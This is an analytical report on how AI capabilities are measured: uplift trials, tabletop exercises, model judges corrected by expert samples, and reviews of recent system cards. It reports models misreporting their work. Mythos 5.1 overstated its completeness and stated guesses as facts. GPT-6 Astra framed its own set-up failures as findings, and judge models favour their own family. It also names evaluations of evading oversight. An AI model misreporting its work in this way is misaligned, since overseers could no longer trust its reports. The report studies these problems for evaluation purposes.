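A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 80% on the other 30. The average saving is 31%, but if the developer withholds those 30 tasks, even a perfectly randomized trial of the rest will measure a saving of only 10%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true speedup.

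Measuring time became harder too, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. Some also submitted different kinds of tasks, or produced work of different quality, when they could use AI.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or giving everybody the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. That would remove much of the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but it would need more people and might drive away even more of the developers who depend on AI.

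A trial on weapons-related skills would use fixed tasks, so participants couldn't pick the easy ones. People could still drop out of the internet-only arm as AI becomes a normal part of work. If the most capable participants leave that arm, the model will seem to help more than it does.

### Tabletop exercises without a comparison arm

Anthropic has also tested models in tabletop exercises, in which people work through a scenario on paper. For Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic and its partner Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with experts in using language models. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. All five teams used the model, and each had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease.

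The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists using the model largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario.

That conclusion requires knowing how large the gap would have been without the model. Suppose generalists average 60 points with the model and specialists average 65. If they would have scored 30 and 60 without it, the model closed most of a 30-point gap. If they would have scored 58 and 63, the gap was already 5 points and the model made almost no difference. The exercise can't distinguish these cases. That would require testing both kinds of team with and without the model, and many more teams of each kind. Even a first and second place finish by the two specialist teams would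 happen by chance one time in ten.

Seven of the nine participants who were asked said they couldn't have completed the task without the model. But people are poor judges of how much a model helps them. METR found in its original trial that developers' estimates of their own speedup could be quite unreliable.

Anthropic held a larger exercise for Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). One scenario was about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other was about rare-earth elements. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first and 14 of 16 in the second said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

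Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from 8.4 days for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is seven and a half times as long as the teams had. These estimates are expert guesses at what a comparison arm would have measured. A longer report also takes longer to reproduce, whether or not its plan is good, so the estimate could nearly double without the model becoming much more useful to an attacker.

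A tabletop exercise without a comparison arm can't measure how much the model helped, but it can still reveal how people use the model and where its advice goes wrong. In the Mythos 5.1 exercise, the model did not flag a trade-off between resistance genes, but specialists noticed it. The low feasibility scores for Mythos 5.2 show that teams fell short even with the model.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the higher biological threshold, but he doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. He also wants to know what number would have triggered the threshold. Reviewers at MCNAIR urged Anthropic to scale up its human-run evaluations when they wrote about Mythos 5.1. Extra teams would help most if some of them worked without the model.

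### Should uplift be the central measure?

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that uplift should become a core measure of AI safety. They say that benchmarks test the model without a user and that most human evaluations use people only as judges. Red teaming involves a user, but it often stops once the model produces something harmful, and it rarely checks what the same person could have done with a search engine. Developers' own thresholds refer to how much a model helps people, so a test should measure that directly.

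*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) reaches a similar position for a different reason. It argues that comparing AI alone with people alone steers developers towards replacing workers, and that evaluations should reward models that make people more effective.

Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as a ratio,

U = performance of people with the model/performance of people without it.

They recommend at least three arms: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone arm shows whether people improve on the model's own performance. If people score 20 alone, the model scores 60 alone, and the two together score 50, the uplift is 2.5 (50/20), but people would have scored higher by submitting the model's answers unchanged.

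A ratio is easy to understand but can hide the size of the risk. A model that raises success from 1% to 5% has a U of 5, while one that raises it from 50% to 90% has a U of only 1.8, although it adds ten times as many successes per attempt. With rubric scores, the ratio also depends on how many points are given for basic work. Scores of 30 and 60 give a U of 2, but if everyone received another 20 points for formatting, U would fall to 1.6. A developer should therefore report the ratio along with each arm's result and the difference between them.

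When nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, though, an infinite U may be due to chance. If all six people in a comparison arm fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 39%.

Small samples have been common. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine earlier evaluations of harmful tasks, only five of which have a published sample size. One of those five had ten people per condition, one had eight, and one had four to six teams. With ten people per condition and a 20% success rate without the model, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the model raises the success rate to nearly 75%. Vaccaro and colleagues also list a ratio of 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in one planning trial and 1.5 in a later trial on the same kind of task, which suggests that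 these figures are unsteady.

One proposal is for trials to have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. To claim safety, developers would have to show that the whole plausible range lies below that effect, not just that they found no significant difference. The proposal uses a U of 5 as an example of a worrying effect. The laboratory trial did reasonably well by that standard, since the interval for its main outcome ended at 2.62. But it falls short if a doubling is worrying, as it might be when many people could attempt the task. The sample size a trial needs therefore depends on a judgment about how large an effect would be dangerous.

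A planning trial with 80 biologists in each of two arms, working 16 hours each, would take 2,560 hours and cost $256,000 at $100 an hour, excluding graders' pay. The laboratory trial scheduled nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time. These costs are small for a frontier developer, but suitable participants are scarce. Anthropic sometimes omits uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier.

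Delay is harder to solve with money. Two new models came out during the laboratory trial, which ended in August 2025, and the paper did not come out until February 2026. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so an eight-week trial of one model would barely have finished before the next appeared.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would fit an equation to past trials, use it to estimate uplift for each new model version, and run another human trial when the estimate crossed a set limit. The idea is sensible, but there is little data to fit the equation to. Four of the nine evaluations in their list have no published ratio, and the other five used different tasks and scoring methods. A saturated benchmark would also be a poor predictor, because its score would hardly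 change while the model's ability to help people kept growing.

If a trial finds that a model provides substantial uplift, a more capable successor with similar tools will probably provide at least as much. A finding of little uplift goes out of date much faster, because the next model may help with tasks that the last one could not. Developers can therefore rely on an old result for longer when it supports stronger safeguards than when it supports weaker ones.

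Some participants also use the model poorly. In the study by Zhang, models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so the novices were not getting the best available answers. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants in the model arm never uploaded an image for the model to examine. It isn't clear that more use would have helped, since people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

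Clumsy prompting is part of what a trial needs to measure if the developer is worried about ordinary novices, but a trial with a four-hour introduction will underestimate the uplift for someone who practises for months. The Mythos 5.1 tabletop exercise dealt with this by pairing each biologist with a skilled user of language models. A full trial could add a third arm with such pairing, alongside novices with the model and novices with only the internet. The difference between the two model arms would show how much more uplift skilled use provides.

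## The same work scored by machines and by experts

Experts can read only a small share of what a model produces during a release assessment, so developers want to know when code or a model judge would reach the same verdict. The most direct way to find out is to score the same outputs both ways. Developers can then use the average difference between the two scores to correct the automated one.

### Code that passes its tests

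In August 2025, METR tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two of the open-source projects in its developer trial. METR's *Research Update* reports that the agent passed the projects' own tests, which it had not seen, in 38% of its attempts (±19 points). METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and found that none was ready to merge into the project's code without substantial further work.

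| Defect | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only the first defect was much rarer among the submissions that passed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, about a third of the time the original programmers spent on a whole task.

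Four passing submissions is a very small sample, though. If half of all such submissions were fit to merge, all four would still fail the review about 6% of the time. The reviewers also didn't run these projects, and they knew that an AI had written the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is long out of date, so the study is now most useful as a pilot for a better one.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes that follow-up. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five models had written for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch.

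The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so some of their rejections reflect a reviewer's taste or a change in standards. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

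The gap seems real, but its size is less certain than METR's error bars suggest, because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 patches, the true figure could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the old human patches, which would make the models look worse by comparison.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write them to check one specific change, not to define every acceptable solution. METR had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task. With a sample this small, the true rate could still be about 16%, but on these tasks the tests were clearly too lenient more often than too strict.

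Whether to use the maintainers' verdict depends on the claim being tested. Many rejections were for code quality, such as breaking a project's style rules, and GPT-5 did substantially worse on this than the Anthropic models. Code quality matters to a company that wants to replace programmers, but an attacker doesn't need tidy code, so passing tests may be more relevant to a cybersecurity threshold. METR also stresses that the models had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human programmers, and that better prompting might fix many of the defects.

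METR found weaker evidence that the gap was growing. Adjusted acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that led the field when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

### A model judge and 47 business experts

A business plan can't be graded with a test suite, so the cheap alternative to an expert is a model judge. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) compared expert and model grading on 413 questions about European business decisions. Its 47 experts wrote the questions from cases in their own careers, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 points that a good answer should cover.

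Two experts independently graded the answers of six models without knowing which model wrote each answer. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules, marked it against the checklist, and ranked the six answers by preference. One question took an expert about five hours, and the whole exercise took more than 4,000 hours. DeepSeek v4-Pro, which wasn't one of the six models, then did the same grading.

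| Model | Rubric, experts | Rubric, judge | Checklist, experts | Checklist, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked the models in the same order as the experts on both measures, which is a good result if the developer only needs a ranking. But it exaggerated the differences between them. On the rubric, the best and worst models were 1.10 points apart according to the experts and 1.82 according to the judge, which overrated the top three and underrated the bottom three.

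On the checklist, the judge scored every model too low, by 4 to 11 percentage points for five of them and by less than 1 for Fable 5, so the close match for Fable 5 is poor evidence that the judge marks checklists accurately. Averages can also agree when individual marks don't, since a judge that wrongly credits 10 items in 100 and wrongly rejects 11 will be only 1 point off overall.

These errors would matter to a developer with a fixed threshold. If the threshold were 55% of the checklist, GPT-5.5 would be above it on the experts' score but below it on the judge's, so a developer relying on the judge would miss an ability that the model has. If the threshold were 4.25 on the rubric, the judge's score for Fable 5 would trigger a false alarm.

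Arnal and colleagues also found that the judge's ranking of the answers agreed better with an individual expert's than two experts' rankings agreed with each other. For rankings based on the rubric, the correlation (Kendall's τ, which compares orderings) was 0.48 between judge and expert and 0.35 between experts. They dismiss the difference as an artifact of the judge's more spread-out scores.

That explanation is incomplete, because Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching a scale doesn't change. A judge that ranks the models in nearly their usual order on every question could get the same result, since it would avoid the random variation in each expert's grading. It could then be better than one expert at identifying the model that is usually best, but miss the questions on which a weaker model gave the better answer. As the table shows, a higher correlation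 doesn't make the judge's scores correct on average.

The absolute scores also can't be read as the share of ordinary business decisions that a model gets right, because the question writers had to rewrite each question until an automated grader gave Claude Haiku 4.5 no more than 60% on the checklist. This took about 30 attempts on average. The filter may have favoured questions that automated graders mark harshly, which could explain part of the judge's low checklist scores. The question writers' own answers to 33 of the questions met 94.9% of the checklist points, but they had also written the checklists.

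### Tied on an index, 17 points apart by hand

In EuroExec, the judge and the experts at least agreed on which model was best. Epoch AI's office tasks show that the top model on a benchmark index may not be the one expert graders rate highest. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted each of 11 tasks once, without human help. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get.

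In October, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's benchmark index, 169 to 166, and both scored 65% on the office tasks. In November, Hong tested their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The new models were roughly level on the index, but when people graded their work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

This comparison differs from the other two because the index and the office tasks contain different work. The 17-point gap may come from the graders, the tasks or both. The small number of tasks could also explain some of it. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the average difference over 11 tasks would be about 17 points, as large as the gap.

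Work that nobody would accept can still get a high rubric score. Hong and colleagues at Epoch say that an editor or manager would have rejected or revised every output included in the October averages. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A rubric with one item for a clear main finding and another for a sound set-up might still give this work half the points.

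Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step. That makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated. A release assessment would be better off keeping such tasks in the record, because removing each task as models master it holds down the average score.

### When to trust a model judge

Random errors in a judge's scores mostly cancel over a thousand outputs, but systematic errors don't. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that model judges tend to give higher grades to models from their own family. These judges may also favour answers that are longer, have a particular style or contain certain keywords. Similarly, the models in Epoch's November test preferred their own output to better work by people.

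The family bias is a problem for developers, who often have their own model available as a judge. If Anthropic used a Claude model to compare a new Claude with a competitor's model, the judge might favor the new Claude because it belongs to the same family. If the judge compared two versions of Claude, the bias might largely cancel, unless the judge resembled one version more than the other. The preference for length is a problem in both cases, because the new model may write more than the model it is compared with.

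A developer can test for some of these biases with little effort. It could take 100 answers, pad each with a paragraph that repeats its content, and have the judge score both versions. Since the padding adds no information, any average rise in score must come from the length. Similarly, the developer could check whether position influences the verdict in a comparison by swapping the order of the two answers.

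Using judges from different companies reduces the effect of biases they don't share. In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) graded investment research by a majority vote of three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They chose these three partly because their majority verdicts closely matched those of nine judges. That supports using three judges instead of nine, but it doesn't show that a financial analyst would agree with them. If three judges each make independent mistakes on 10% of the items, the majority is wrong on 2.8%, but if all three make the same mistakes, it is wrong on 10%.

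FrontierFinance probably suits model judges better than EuroExec, because its experts broke each task down in advance. They wrote 11,543 yes-or-no criteria for 220 questions, and 74% of them require a specific fact. For those, a judge has to find the fact in the answer, not decide whether the answer is good. This works less well for a new laboratory plan, where the expert's most important observation may be a flaw that nobody thought to put in the criteria.

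RAND, a US research organization, warns that model judges disagree with experts especially in specialized scientific and safety-critical fields, which cover most of a release assessment. A judge that scores business advice well may therefore score virology badly. UK AISI recommends checking a judge on the specific task before relying on it, which still requires some expert scores.

### Correcting the judge with a double-scored sample

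Those expert scores can do more than approve or reject the judge. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 outputs a mean score of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. An expert and the judge then both score another 100 outputs from the same model on the same kind of task, and the expert's scores are 0.12 lower on average. The corrected estimate is

0.70 + (−0.12) = 0.58.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. In general,

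estimate = mean judge score on the large set + mean of (expert − judge) on the sample.

The large set makes the first term precise but leaves it biased, and the sample measures that bias. If both sets are random draws from the same outputs, the judge's average error cancels out, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but still right on average.

How much less precise follows from the variance. Let N be the number of outputs that only the judge scores and n the number that both score. Let j be the standard deviation of the judge's scores, e that of the expert's scores and d that of the differences between them. Because the two sets don't overlap, their variances add:

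variance of the corrected estimate = j²/N + d²/n.

If the developer ignored the judge and averaged the expert's n scores, the variance would be e²/n. The correction is better when j²/N + d²/n is smaller than e²/n. Since d² = e² + j² − 2rej, where r is the correlation between the expert's and the judge's scores, this happens when

r > (j/2e) × (1 + n/N).

With N = 1,000, n = 100 and equally spread scores (j = e), the correlation has to be above 0.55. The table uses a standard deviation of 0.25 for both:

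| Correlation between judge and expert | Margin of the corrected estimate | Expert scores needed for the same margin without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | ±0.060 | 67 |
| 0.55 | ±0.049 | 100 |
| 0.80 | ±0.035 | 200 |
| 0.90 | ±0.027 | 333 |
| 0.95 | ±0.022 | 500 |

At a correlation of 0.80, the 100 double-scored outputs give an estimate as precise as 200 scored by the expert alone. If the capability threshold is a mean of 0.62, the corrected estimate of 0.58 has an interval entirely below it, from 0.545 to 0.615. An average of 0.58 from the expert's 100 scores alone would have an interval from 0.53 to 0.63, which includes the threshold. The judge's uncorrected scores would give the worst estimate, 0.70 with a margin of only ±0.015.

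In the first row, the correction is worse than throwing the judge's scores away. A developer can avoid this by giving the judge less weight:

estimate = expert mean on the sample + w × (judge mean on the large set − judge mean on the sample).

With w = 1 this is the original formula, and with w = 0 it is the expert's average. The variance is lowest at w = re/(j(1 + n/N)). For a correlation of 0.30 and equal spreads, w is about 0.27, and the 100 double-scored outputs give about the same precision as 109 scored by the expert alone. The gain is tiny, but the judge does not make the estimate worse. In practice the developer has to estimate w from the sample, which adds a little error.

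Noise in the experts' scores limits how strongly a judge's scores can correlate with them. In EuroExec, the rubric scores of two experts correlated at only 0.29. Even a judge that perfectly predicted experts' average score would correlate at about 0.54 (the square root of 0.29) with one expert's scores. On the checklist, where the experts' scores correlated at 0.52, the limit is about 0.72. So vague rubrics also reduce what a developer can gain from a good judge.

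### What the correction requires

The double-scored outputs must be a random sample. Suppose the judge overrates the better half of the outputs by 0.20 and the worse half by 0.04, an average of 0.12. If the experts read only the better half because those outputs look more interesting, the correction becomes −0.20 and the estimate drops to 0.50. A developer can still have experts read more of the better half, as long as it averages the differences between judge and expert scores separately for each half and gives the two halves equal weight.

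The sample must also come from the model under assessment. In EuroExec, the rubric correction would have been −0.08 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.40 for Fable 5. Applying the Opus 4.8 correction to Fable 5 would have lowered its score from 4.54 to 4.46, but the experts gave it 4.14. Since the judge overrated the strongest model most, reusing an old correction is riskiest for the models that need a careful release assessment.

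The experts shouldn't see the judge's scores, which might influence their own. As with benchmark items, the developer also shouldn't tune the judge's prompt on the 100 outputs the experts score, or the correction will be too small.

The estimate's accuracy also depends on the experts' accuracy, because the method shifts the judge's average to match theirs. If one strict expert scores the whole sample 0.10 lower than most colleagues would, the estimate falls by 0.10. The margin of error doesn't include this, because it covers only the choice of outputs and not the choice of expert. Dividing the sample among several experts, with some outputs scored by more than one, would at least reveal the problem. This is necessary because expert judgments vary. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected about a third of the code that their own projects had once accepted.

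Finally, the correction applies to averages, while some thresholds concern the best output a model can produce. If one output in 500 contains a dangerous insight, a random sample of 100 will miss it 82% of the time, and finding it would hardly change the mean. For these thresholds, experts should also read the outputs that the judge scored highest, and the developer should exclude those extra readings from the correction.

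## What recent release assessments contained

A system card can serve as a case report on how a developer reached its decision. The card Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 is worth examining because it is detailed and several of its scores seem to contradict the decision.

### The evaluations of Mythos 5.1

The table lists the capability evaluations that Anthropic used to judge whether Mythos 5.1 had reached one of its risk thresholds. Each test or exercise with a reported result counts once, however many runs or variants it had, and the observations staff collected from everyday use count as one exercise. The counts exclude tests of safeguards, tests of general usefulness, and indexes calculated from other tests. "Human-run" means people worked with the model or graded its output.

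| Risk | Automated | Human-run | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 5 | 3 | Virology planning tasks, virology questions, DNA-order screening, RNA design, virus-shell prediction; expert red teaming, non-expert red teaming, tabletop exercise |
| Automated AI research | 4 | 1 | CoBench and three METR tests; staff observations |
| Hacking | 4 | 0 | ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, ExploitGym |
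| Evading human oversight | 4 | 0 | SHADE-Arena, LinuxArena, acting only very rarely, controlling written reasoning |
| Influence campaigns | 1 | 0 | A simulated campaign |
| Total | 18 | 4 | |

METR did not specify how it scored its three tests, so the table treats them as automated.

People took part in only four of the 22 evaluations, but Anthropic relied mainly on those four for its two hardest decisions, which concerned novel biological weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic names uplift trials among its methods but reports no result from one for this model. None of the eight chemical and biological evaluations compared people who had the model with people who didn't.

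Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, helped build all three automated tests for the lower biological threshold. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied unpublished data for the two automated tests for the higher threshold, so the model could not have memorized the answers.

### High scores below the threshold

The lower threshold concerns help for people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. A model reaches the higher threshold if it lets a well-resourced team develop a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. For each automated test, Anthropic sets a mark above which it considers the result notable.

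| Automated test | Threshold | Mark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two virology planning tasks | Lower | 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Lower | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| DNA-order screening | Lower | All 10 targets | 1 of 10 |
| RNA prediction and design | Higher | 75th percentile of 57 people; a second mark at the best person | Passed the first mark |
| Virus-shell prediction | Higher | The score of a public protein model | Passed |

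Mythos 5.1's most striking result was on the virology questions, where it scored more than two and a half times the experts' average. But those questions concern the lower threshold, which Anthropic already treats the model as having reached, so the score doesn't contradict the decision on the higher threshold.

Small score differences on the same test mean little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their ranking. Changes of that size can't explain the gap between 0.58 and 0.221.

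The two tests for the higher threshold are harder to reconcile with the decision. In the first, Mythos 5.1 received RNA sequences with a score for each, but no explanation of what the scores measured. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score well. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people at the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1 passed the 75th percentile on both parts, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person at prediction. In the second test, it predicted which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble correctly. Using only its own reasoning, it did better than a simple application of ESM-2, a public model trained on protein data.

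Anthropic regards these abilities as necessary for the higher threshold but not sufficient. On that view, a low score would have ruled the threshold out, whereas a high score only removes one reason for saying "no". Anthropic found its other reasons in the human-run evaluations, where reviewers reported four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying:

- The model rarely had ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to return to the same design however people prompted it.
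- It accepted weak premises and overlooked how errors compound over a long project.
- It almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misrepresented what a cited work had found.
- It gave estimates without hedging and planned work that ignored stated limits on staff or laboratory space.

Anthropic's STEM Fellows, who took part in red teaming for the first time, had a similar experience. Their plans were only marginally feasible, and they needed their own knowledge to ask the model useful questions.

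Some of these weaknesses are stronger evidence than others that the model falls below the higher threshold. A well-resourced team would probably employ competent biologists, who could check a citation or notice an impossible schedule. The lack of new ideas matters more, because the team would need a world-leading specialist largely for new ideas. Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on whether its reviewers judged the model's originality correctly.

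The reviewers also generally used an earlier, helpful-only snapshot of the model. Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version, though it readily found similar ones in the final model, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. Testing a weaker version would make the released model look less dangerous than it is. As a precaution, Anthropic restricted access to sensitive biology research on Mythos 5.1, as it had for Mythos 5, so a mistaken "no" would do less harm.

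Anthropic plans to retire the DNA-order test, the only one of the five on which Mythos 5.1 clearly fell short. There is good reason to drop the test, because its automatic grader can pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that would. But unless Anthropic replaces it or raises the marks on the other tests, a similarly capable successor will score above at least the first mark on every remaining automated biology test.

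A high score for harmful manipulation led to a different verdict. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran a simulated influence campaign and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seems saturated and the targets were simulated. This judgment is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the model could manipulate real people.

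In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher biological threshold either. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the new card, Anthropic describes the model as very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but prone to overestimating the novelty of minor variations on existing work. The teams in the tabletop exercise also had trouble with the software around the model, so their results may understate the model's ability.

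Anthropic announced on the day of the release that the same model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. This is compatible with the model's poor originality, because a team planning a new research programme has to choose its own question, while an open problem already provides one. Still, the results make it risky to assume that poor originality will hold future models back for long.

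### Two companies' hacking thresholds

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after the Mythos 5.1 card appeared. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which settled the question raised by preliminary evidence in August. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cybersecurity tiers but said the model was approaching the upper one.

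Astra seems to be better at hacking than Claude Fable 5.1. *GPT-6 Astra*, by noze, lists ExploitGym scores of 42.4% for Astra and 30.4% for Fable. The 30.4% probably belongs to Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable with looser safeguards, because Anthropic published no hacking results for Fable.

The two companies also define their top levels differently. OpenAI describes Astra as able to find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out new attacks on them, without step-by-step human direction. Anthropic's upper tier requires a model to carry out whole operations on its own, develop new attack methods and adapt to stay inside a system. A model could plausibly meet the first description and not the second, so readers can't tell from the labels alone how far apart the two models are.

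All four of Anthropic's hacking evaluations were automated. In ExploitBench, for example, the model receives a flawed version of the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build an attack. A program awards up to 16 flags for progress, from reaching the flaw to running code of the attacker's choice. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags over 41 flaws, with five attempts at each. OpenAI's evidence for Astra included expert-led assessments and at least four named benchmarks.

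Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version labelled June–August 2026, according to noze's table. The flaws in that version may be harder. If they were discovered in those months, they are also less likely to have been in Astra's training data, which would make the 39.0% score more relevant to a threshold about previously unknown flaws.

Despite the different labels, both companies restricted what most users could do. OpenAI initially let only a group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Anthropic placed Fable 5.1 in the lower tier but still added safeguards that block potentially harmful hacking.

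### Evidence on automated AI research

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 met neither condition.

Anthropic's assessment of replacement gave the most weight to its staff's experience with the model before release. Staff found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, ignored important instructions and kept repeating actions that weren't working. Anthropic did not quote specific examples. It also skipped its older automated tests of AI research because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them.

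CoBench, a newer internal test, gives the model a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date. The model has to find the cause of a real problem that the company's engineers solved, and a model judge compares its answer with theirs. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, although Anthropic's impression is that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The company suggests the score may be misleading because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations. That is plausible, but a benchmark is a weak check on staff impressions if the company trusts the impressions when the two disagree.

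METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed scores on 212 benchmarks, sent Anthropic a questionnaire, interviewed a staff member, and had ten business days to run three tests of its own. Mythos 5.1 was especially strong at a contest to train a small language model quickly, where it could measure its progress as it went. It was below expert level on a test of open-ended research and one of conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but would noticeably speed up researchers.

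The size of that speedup is harder to establish. In April, Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without AI, and the average answer was about four times. But Anthropic estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled. Both could be true, because if half of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments to run, making the other half four times as fast makes the whole project only 1/(0.5 + 0.125), or 1.6, times as fast.

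METR suspected that the staff had overestimated their own gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called the evidence on acceleration extremely limited and said the survey answers didn't clearly correspond to any particular measure of uplift. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

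Anthropic also tracks an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Like NIST's analysis, it treats results as depending on both the model's ability and the test's difficulty. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, Opus 5 scored 160.73, and Mythos 5 scored 159.46. Each score has a 95% interval roughly ten points wide, so the index gives little reason to rank one of these models above another.

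Even those intervals may be too narrow. Anthropic recalculates the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range. Dropping a fifth of the benchmarks changes a score less than choosing a new set would. For a simple average, an interval made this way is about half as wide as an ordinary confidence interval.

### Has research at Anthropic doubled its pace?

The index is more useful for measuring the pace of progress over several years. Anthropic's models had followed a fairly straight line until Mythos Preview, which scored well above it. Anthropic concluded in the Mythos 5.1 card that this was a one-off jump and that later models had improved at about the old rate.

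METR came to a different conclusion in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on the index have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding 19 months, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

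Over a short period, a one-time jump is easy to confuse with a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index usually rises 10 points a year, but one year an unusual model adds an extra 8. The index rises 18 points that year, 1.8 times the usual amount, but only 10 the next year.

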